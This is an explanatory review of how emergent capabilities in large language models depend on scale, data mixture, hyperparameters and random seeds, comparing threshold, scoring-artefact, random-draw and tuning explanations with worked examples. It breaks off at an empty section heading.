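# How sensitive emergent capabilities are to training scale, data mixture and hyperparameters

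## Training runs, recipes and what counts as a jump

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its recipe consists of the number of parameters (adjustable weights), the amount of training text, the mixture of sources for that text, and the training settings. Using more parameters and text generally gives a better model, and the average improvement is smooth enough to fit with a formula. But some abilities stayed near zero through several model sizes and then appeared. Since 2022, researchers have argued over what these jumps are. A broader worry is that a small change to the recipe, or only to the random numbers used in training, might give a developer a model with different abilities or less safe behavior than expected.

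### From random weights to an assistant

A training run is one complete training of a model, from random starting weights to a final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Most of the run is pretraining, which repeats the same step many times. In each step, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a mid-sized model with 7 billion parameters that took 1.1 million steps of about 20 million tokens each, or roughly 22 trillion tokens in total.

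The data mixture is the set of sources that the training tokens come from, and each source's share is its mixing ratio. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the mixture for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models as 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.89% computer code and 2.56% mathematical web pages, with the small remainder from research papers and encyclopedias. Developers choose these ratios, which can differ greatly from the proportions in the text they collected. Code made up only about 1.5% of the text in the Olmo pool, and the team repeated it about three times on average to raise its share to nearly 7%. To choose the ratios, they trained many small proxy models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula to the results.

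Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, about 1.9 trillion for the larger K2-Horizon models). The post-training stages then turn the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, training on pairs of answers shifts the model toward the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score.

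Olmo 3 went through these in that order, but not every model does. The Chinese company DeepSeek first makes separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards trains a single model to match them all (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Post-training involves more trial and error than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues write that its theory is less developed, so they ran the stages several times with different settings and kept what worked. What works for one model can fail on another. When the K2 Team applied their mathematics reinforcement learning to the smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, its outputs became too similar, and they had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

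### What the developer sets and what chance sets

The developer sets the number of parameters, N, the number of training tokens, D, the data mixture, and the hyperparameters, which are the fixed training settings. Three common ones are the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, the batch size, which is the number of tokens used in each update, and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) adds the schedule for lowering the learning rate, the choice of optimiser and the ratio of a network's width to its depth.

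It is hard to change one of these without changing the others. The 7-billion and 32-billion K2-Horizon models were trained on the same corpus with the same batch size and weight decay, which is about as clean as published comparisons of model size get. But the larger model has 64 layers rather than 36, and half the peak learning rate. When a graph has model size on the horizontal axis, several other variables are usually changing too.

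The rest of a run depends on random choices, which are set by a number called the seed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use the term in the usual way, for whatever controls the starting weights and the order of the data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the effects of those two separately, by retraining one configuration several times and taking the standard deviation of the final scores. Runs with the same seed can still differ, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *The FID Lottery* (2026) encountered this problem with an image generator, and DeepSeek wrote special low-level code to avoid it.

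When machines fail or the training error suddenly spikes during a large run, the team rewinds to an earlier checkpoint. According to *K2-Horizon*, the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining went back 43 times, once by more than 22,000 steps, while the 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus went back only one time. The recipe includes the rule for when to rewind, but it doesn't determine how often a run will need to.

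### Compute and the scaling law

Parameters and tokens together determine the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the optimiser works out the correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on any given token, so N should be the number of active parameters. A model with more parameters can therefore take less compute to train. The K2-Horizon flagship has 375 billion parameters but activates about 23.6 billion per token, so training it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The dense 32-billion model used every parameter on 21.9 trillion tokens, which took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or twice as many.

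The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next token. Lower is better. A loss of 2.53 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 12.6, taking the geometric average, and a loss of 2.13 means about 1 in 8.4. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and proposed a scaling law, a formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of scale:

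L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is never wholly predictable. The A term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the B term is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

The constants come from fitting the formula to finished runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data and found that the published constants fitted it badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens this gives

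L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530

The other rows below come from multiplying both N and D by ten, then by ten again. The last column uses the original constants at full precision.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, refitted constants | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 2.106 |
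| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 1.897 |

The refitted column shows no jumps. Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, and a modest change of recipe has very little effect. For example, 10% more parameters in the first row would lower the loss by about 0.012. But the two sets of constants give almost the same loss for the small model and increasingly different losses for larger ones. The model in the last row is much larger than any in the fit, the largest of which had a little over 16 billion parameters, so even a smooth curve can predict its loss poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on held-out runs and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs widened.

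### Sensitivity, discontinuity and run-to-run variation

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a capability is a specific task that a model can do, as measured by a stated test and score. People who call a capability "unpredictable" or say it "emerged suddenly" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The numbers below are invented and all concern a programming test marked out of 100.

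A capability is sensitive to the recipe if a small change in the recipe has a large effect on it. This can happen without a jump. Suppose the model scores 20 with 4% code in its mixture, 25 with 5%, 30 with 6%, and so on. A developer who got the ratio slightly wrong would notice the difference, but the score rises steadily enough that anyone could predict the fourth result from the first three.

Discontinuity means that the effect occurs within a narrow range of the variable being changed. For example, a model's test score might be 3 at every ratio from 4% to 7% code, 60 at 8%, and 61 at 12%. The mixture hardly matters over most of that range, and an experimenter who compared only 4% with 7% would report that the score was insensitive to code. How narrow the range looks also depends on how closely the experiments are spaced. The two largest versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 13 billion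 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady improvement between those sizes would look the same as a sudden jump.

Run-to-run variation can produce large differences in score without any change to the recipe. Five runs with 6% code, identical except for the seed, score 4, 58, 3, 61 and 59. These outcomes are bimodal, meaning that they fall into two separate clusters, here failed and successful runs. Their mean is 37, which is not close to any run's score.

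Run-to-run variation can easily look like a discontinuity. Suppose a run has a 20% chance of learning the task at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large one, and a developer trains one model of each. In 64% of such experiments, the models will fail up to some size and succeed from there on. The graph will then show a perfect threshold, even though the underlying chance rose in even steps. The only way to tell this apart from a real jump is to train several models of the same size, which almost nobody can afford to do at large sizes.

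### The 2022 definition and four views of it

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the word "emergent" to this debate in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent when small models lack it and it "is present in larger models", and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against scale, an emergent ability appears as scores near random guessing up to a critical threshold and well above random guessing beyond that threshold.

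Taken literally, the definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The sharp jump appears only in the description of the graph, and the definition does not specify what score counts as "present". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly when answers are scored as right or wrong but improves continuously on a finer measure. The threshold is not fixed either. Wei and colleagues say that better data might bring out an ability with less compute or fewer parameters, so emergence depends on the whole training recipe and not on scale alone.

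Four views have grown up around these jumps:

- **The threshold view**, that of Wei and colleagues, is that some capabilities are missing below a critical scale and appear once models pass it.
- **The scoring view**, which Schaeffer and colleagues put forward in 2023 and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, is that all-or-nothing scores manufacture the jumps while the probabilities underneath improve smoothly.
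- **The random-draw view**, from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, is that a single run really does either learn a skill or miss it, and that greater scale gradually raises the odds of learning it.
- **The tuning view**, from Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is that poorly tuned hyperparameters cause much of the irregularity in small models, and that sensitivity to them fades with scale.

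Most of the disagreement shows up in a thought experiment in which fifty models are trained from one recipe, each with a different seed, at the size where some capability seems to appear. The models should perform similarly if the threshold depends on size alone, but split into two groups if the random-draw view is right. The scoring view implies that rescoring the same models with partial credit should blur any sharp divide into a continuum. However, Zhao and colleagues report that in their much smaller experiments, the two clusters remained after the change of score.

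Testing the tuning view requires a different experiment, one that varies the hyperparameters and measures how many settings come close to the best result. Because Lourie and colleagues measured loss, the view also depends on their assumption that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if the pretraining data is the same, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. Zhao and colleagues dispute that loss is such a reliable guide to capabilities. If they are right, a developer could tune a recipe perfectly, reach the predicted loss, and still not know which skills the finished model would have.

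## The view that capabilities appear at a threshold of scale

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that adding more of the same thing can produce a new kind of behavior. A lump of uranium, for instance, can sustain a chain reaction only if it is large enough. Steinhardt (2022) applied this idea to machine learning in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. One of his examples was GPT-3's ability to translate after seeing a few translated sentences. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 5 to 25 between about 100 million and 400 million parameters, although nobody had designed the models to translate this way. Steinhardt concluded that people who forecast AI by extending trends should expect those trends to break more and more often.

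Wei and colleagues took their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and looked for cases of it. Jason Wei, the lead author, later defended the idea in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He points out that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with roughly a thousandth of the compute, while "other behaviors are not predictable even with 2x less compute". Wei accepts that the jump would become a slope if somebody trained models at every size in between. But he argues that scores would still be flat below some size, so a forecaster couldn't tell from them where the rise will begin. On some tests, scores even fall over several model sizes before rising sharply, so extrapolation would predict the wrong direction.

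### What the 2022 curves showed

Most of the evidence came from few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples in its prompt and then answers a new question, with no change to its weights. Wei and colleagues gathered scores for several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table lists some of the points where scores rose above chance, along with the next smaller model in each family.

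| Test | Family | First model above chance | Its training compute | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion |
| Mixed 2- and 3-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ | 29 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion |
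| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 billion |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion |

The Word in Context test best illustrates the threshold view. GPT-3 failed it at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which also reads text in only one direction, passed with about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

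Training and prompting techniques can also have thresholds. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, beat direct answers only above about 10²³ training operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped those with 68 billion.

The largest collection of cases came from BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tests from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. Scores on 58 rose smoothly with scale. Scores on another 25 first rose above chance with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model, and scores on 42 more did so only with PaLM. That makes 67 emergent tasks, about a third of the total. On 45 tasks, including program synthesis and sudoku, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because scores had no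 relation to model size.

It is less clear what the emergent tasks have in common. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the BIG-bench authors, reports that the project found gradual improvement on tasks that depend on knowledge and breakthroughs on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring. Wei and colleagues found no such pattern. The categories with the highest share of emergent tasks in their count included analogies, truthfulness and emotional understanding, while arithmetic ranked surprisingly low. If needing several steps were the main cause of jumps, arithmetic should have been near the top.

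### The claim in 2025 and 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* still used the 2022 definition in October 2026. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper and credits it with making the comparison to a phase transition rigorous. That credit is generous, because Wei and colleagues used "phase transition" to describe a shape on a graph and offered no theory of what changes inside the model at the threshold.

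Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to the word "emergent". In complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible, as when fluid dynamics replaces the tracking of every molecule. The change need not be abrupt, and an abrupt change in a test score is not evidence of a simpler description. They would want to see new internal representations in the network. They also repeat the usual figures for three-digit addition: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The table above therefore counts the 13-billion model as having acquired an ability even though it got more than nine in ten problems wrong.

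The thresholds have moved. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), mid-sized models trained with specialised pretraining, carefully filtered text and reinforcement learning often match or beat much larger ones at reasoning.

### Room for the procedure

One reason to expect thresholds is that a small network may have too few layers or parameters to perform a task. A transformer, the design behind all these models, passes each token through its layers in order, and each layer can build only on results from earlier layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with *l* steps, each depending on the last, might need a number of layers proportional to *l*. For knowledge tests, a model that can't look anything up would need enough parameters to store the facts.

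*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. This is a clear case of a threshold because changing the scoring would not enable a model with too few layers to solve the problem.

It is harder to say how many of the 2022 thresholds have this cause. A model that writes down intermediate steps gets another pass through its layers for every token it writes, so the minimum depth applies only to answers given without those steps. LaMDA models with as few as 40 million parameters got better at 8-digit addition when researchers fine-tuned them to write out the steps. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add 4- and 5-digit numbers from examples in a prompt. The two sizes aren't directly comparable because one result used fine-tuning and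 the other used prompting, but the gap is so large that GPT-3's smaller models probably had enough parameters to do addition.

### Skills learned whole

Any account of thresholds also has to explain why the loss is so smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps. They make three assumptions:

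1. Prediction depends on a list of separate skills, or "quanta", and a model either has a skill or lacks it.
2. Models learn the skills in order of usefulness, so a bigger model has the smaller model's skills plus some more.
3. The frequency with which text calls on each skill follows a power law. If p_k is the share of tokens that need the k-th skill, then

p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

If each missing skill adds the same amount of loss on the tokens that need it, the loss of a model with the first n skills exceeds the minimum by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

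When α = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k², so the first skill matters for 60.8% of tokens, the second for 15.2%, the third for 6.8%, the fourth for 3.8%, and so on without end. This example assumes that each skill takes up a million parameters and that the loss on a token is one unit higher when the model lacks the skill for it.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Loss above the minimum | Score on a test of skill 8 |
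|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.392 | 0% |
| 2 million | 2 | 0.240 | 0% |
| 4 million | 4 | 0.135 | 0% |
| 8 million | 8 | 0.071 | 100% |
| 16 million | 16 | 0.037 | 100% |

Each doubling of model size removes between 39% and 48% of the remaining loss, with no unusual drop at 8 million parameters. Going from 7 million to 8 million parameters lowers the loss by less than 0.01 but raises the test score from complete failure to complete success.

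The amount of training data has a similar effect. If a model must see 1,000 examples to learn a skill, it needs about 105,000 tokens of text to learn skill 8 and about 421,000 to learn skill 16, so learning twice as many skills takes about four times as much text.

Scores would not jump on every test. They would rise in stages on a test that draws on skills 3, 8 and 15, and would appear to rise smoothly on one that draws on hundreds of scattered skills. This would explain the mixture of curves in BIG-bench. It also undercuts part of the 2022 claim, because a forecaster who could estimate how often the training text requires a skill could, in principle, predict when a model will learn it.

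Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly.

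The results on real language were much less tidy. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models from Pythia, an open family with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several. They then sorted 10,000 tokens into clusters that seemed to use the same skill. Cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, which they considered uncertain by at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory's prediction of −1.08, but the measurement is too imprecise to rule out many other theories. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest", and concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

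Later researchers have adjusted the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to derive a scaling law for developers who run out of new text, on the reasoning that repeating documents adds no new rare skills.

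### Why small models miss rare tasks

The quantization model assumes that a small network fills up with common skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) examine how this happens and whether more training could compensate for it.

Supporters of this view begin with the scaling law. In the refitted version from the previous section, a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited text would reach a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.131 after training on only 200 billion tokens. If the formula holds when extrapolated that far, which Huang and colleagues note is not guaranteed, the larger model has learned something that the smaller one could not learn from any amount of text.

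They trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. Each task had several features to learn, and some contributed more to the answer than others. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength.

In an invented example, one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying strength by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. In the experiments, ten times more training did not help the narrow networks with the tasks they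 had missed.

The cause was interference. Even a narrow network learned a little of the rare task from a batch with rare examples, but updates for common tasks overwrote it before the next rare examples arrived. A wide network had already learned the common tasks well, so they produced only weak updates, and its progress on the rare task could build up. When Huang and colleagues delivered the same number of rare examples in larger but less frequent batches, all the networks learned less, and the narrow ones had the largest drop.

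They then repeated the test with language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens from the Allen Institute's open corpus. They inserted made-up tasks into this text. In one, each of 100 random words had a secret value from 0 to 99, and the model had to learn which of two words had the lower value. With 10 to 100 examples in every batch of about 4 million tokens, models with equal general loss did about equally well on the task, whatever their size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones continued to improve.

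Measurements of the weight updates were consistent with the interference explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction needed for the inserted task, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 (0 means no overlap). In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was close to zero, at 0.00008 ± 0.02.

This is better evidence for a real effect of size than the 2022 curves, because the models were trained on the same text in the same order. However, the inserted tasks are artificial, the largest model is small by current standards, and every size used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Huang and colleagues also suggest that adding more examples of the task may be a more efficient way to teach it than using a larger model.

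### One run per size

The main weakness of the early evidence is that each point on the 2022 graphs represents a single model, so some of the thresholds could be due to chance. The points are also far apart. In the table above, Gopher passes TruthfulQA at 280 billion parameters, but the next smaller model had 7.1 billion, about a fortieth of the size.

Some models also differed in how much text they were trained on. GPT-3 used the same amount at every size, as did PaLM, but LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model trained on 132 billion tokens and the next larger one on 292 billion. The text therefore more than doubled at the same step in size where arithmetic appeared. Chinchilla's text grew almost sevenfold between the two models on either side of its MMLU threshold.

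Comparisons across model families are even harder to interpret. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, even though it had fewer parameters and used less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from architectural differences such as splitting numbers into digits. Nobody has separated these causes, because that would require retraining models of that size many times.

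Michaud and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their Pythia curves, where the sharp drops on single tokens could be noise because there is only one seed per size. Even in their parity experiments, results were more erratic across network sizes than across amounts of data, and they suspected that the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

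## The view that jumps come from how performance is scored

When an arithmetic test marks answers only as right or wrong, a model that gets four of five digits right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that this scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The BIG-bench team had already noticed that the loss on some tasks improved smoothly while accuracy jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into a formula and tested its predictions.

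### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument starts from the loss. If a model's loss on each token of the answer is L, it gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−L), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. Now suppose that the test gives a point only if all K tokens of the answer are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

score ≈ p^K

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

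| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 eliminates three errors per answer, but the exact-match score only reaches 11%. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 eliminates fewer than two errors and brings the score to 90%. A graph of the error counts in the middle column would show steady progress. These counts are close to token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

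Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent and that one step in their appendix uses an approximation that is not rigorous. The formula therefore describes the shape of a curve better than it predicts exact scores.

The formula fits GPT-3's three-digit addition scores surprisingly well. Scores rose from 1% to 8% to 80% over the three largest models. Under the formula, the negative logarithm of the score equals K times the loss, so K times the loss was 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. If the loss follows a power law in model size, extrapolating from the first two values gives 0.24 for the largest model, or a score of 79%. This calculation was made in hindsight and is sensitive to rounding. If the true score of the smallest of the three models were 0.5% or 1.5%, the prediction would be 87% or 71%. Still, a smooth curve would produce roughly the observed jump from 8% to 80%.

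### Tests too small to register success

That calculation was possible only because the smaller models got some answers right. Often they score zero, possibly because the test has too few questions. On a test with 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with a 0.1% chance on each question, like the one in the first row of the table, has a 90% chance of getting all 100 wrong. On 10,000 questions, it would average ten correct answers. Exact-match scoring makes this problem worse because a model with a fairly good chance of getting each token right can have a tiny chance of getting the whole answer right.

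Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured these tiny chances by having a model answer the same question up to 100,000 times, until an answer passed. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success rates of around 1 in 100,000 rose steadily with model size. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that the largest would pass 5.99% of attempts on HumanEval, a programming test, and it did. Their other forecasts were less exact. On a test of guessing films from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

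Hu and colleagues kept the strict pass-or-fail standard, so their result does not depend on giving credit for wrong answers. But the method does not work for multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and vision

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three settings. They first gave the four publicly available GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy appeared to jump with scale, but when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. With more test questions, they found that every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K predicts.

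The second result, that small models sometimes got the whole answer right, is stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on how the model sizes are spaced. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and four points so far apart can't show whether a curve is smooth or has a jump.

For BIG-bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results because many of the models were private. The paper argues that if a jump came from the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable score, but at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods showed possible jumps. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps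 on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two methods. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The count of 5 in 39 depends on a formula for detecting jumps, which divides the total change in score by the typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used.

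They also point out that anyone who searches enough combinations will find some jumps by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and 10 model families. (They put the total at about a million combinations, but the product is 88,000.)

In the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Networks that read handwritten digits showed a similar jump when they earned a point only for getting several images in a row right. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but only rescoring a particular language model can settle whether the scoring rule produced a jump in that model.

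The paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but it doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That doesn't follow from the experiments, which mostly rescored existing models. Finding a smooth measure afterwards is much easier than knowing beforehand which measure to extrapolate.

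### Where multiple-choice tests lose the trend

A year later, members of the same group asked why forecasting was still so hard. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the scoring of multiple-choice questions from beginning to end:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it could write next.
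2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Give a point if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after step 1. Step 2 did not change the rank correlations, because converting a logarithm keeps the models in the same order. After step 3, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 reduced the correlations further. They found the same general pattern across five model families and twelve benchmarks.

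The problem begins at step 3, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. The model earns the point if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but not if it all goes to one of them. The following invented example shows what can happen as models grow.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Each of the other two | Right option's share | Result |
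|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 40% | correct |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 42% | incorrect |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 78% | correct |

The probability of the right option rises steadily with model size, thirtyfold in total, but the medium model misses a question that the small one got right. Real models behave somewhat like this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, presumably because they get better at recognising plausible answers. Among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude.

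These fluctuations don't cancel out over a long test, because a shift from one wrong option to another affects the result only if one of them was close to overtaking the right option. A forecaster would need to predict every wrong option on every question. The 2024 paper offers some evidence that this might be possible but does not attempt it.

This result weakens the advice to use continuous scores. The Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, but in 2024 it barely restored the lost correlation with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answer options. A score can therefore change smoothly with scale and still be a poor predictor of the next model's performance.

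### When only the whole answer is useful

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under softer scores but doubts that this matters. He argues that if the answer to 15 + 23 is 38, then 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that strong claims of emergence come as much from the choice of measurement as from what the models do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied in the same article that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

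The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares emergent abilities to learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar because every step in a long chain has to go right. If a programming job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 97% of steps right will finish about 5% of jobs. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%.

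The formula p^K explains why performance can jump without any sudden change inside the model, but it also implies that useful or dangerous abilities can arrive quickly. Measuring the individual steps would give some warning, but as the blog post points out, nobody may know how to divide a task into steps before a model has solved it.

Wei's main challenge was that he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute could predict exact-match scores, though he agreed that one that could would be very valuable. Hu and colleagues have since provided some evidence for small models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, provided more, using Pythia models that wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's chance of solving a problem from the probability it gives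 to a reference solution. The formula's constants hardly changed even when they fitted it only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest one. For similar stability, a formula based on compute alone needed models within a factor of about 100 of the largest one's compute.

However, the two formulas predicted the largest model's success rate about equally well. To use the first formula on a model that has not been trained yet, a developer would also have to predict the probability that the model will assign to the reference solutions.

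### Jumps in continuous scores

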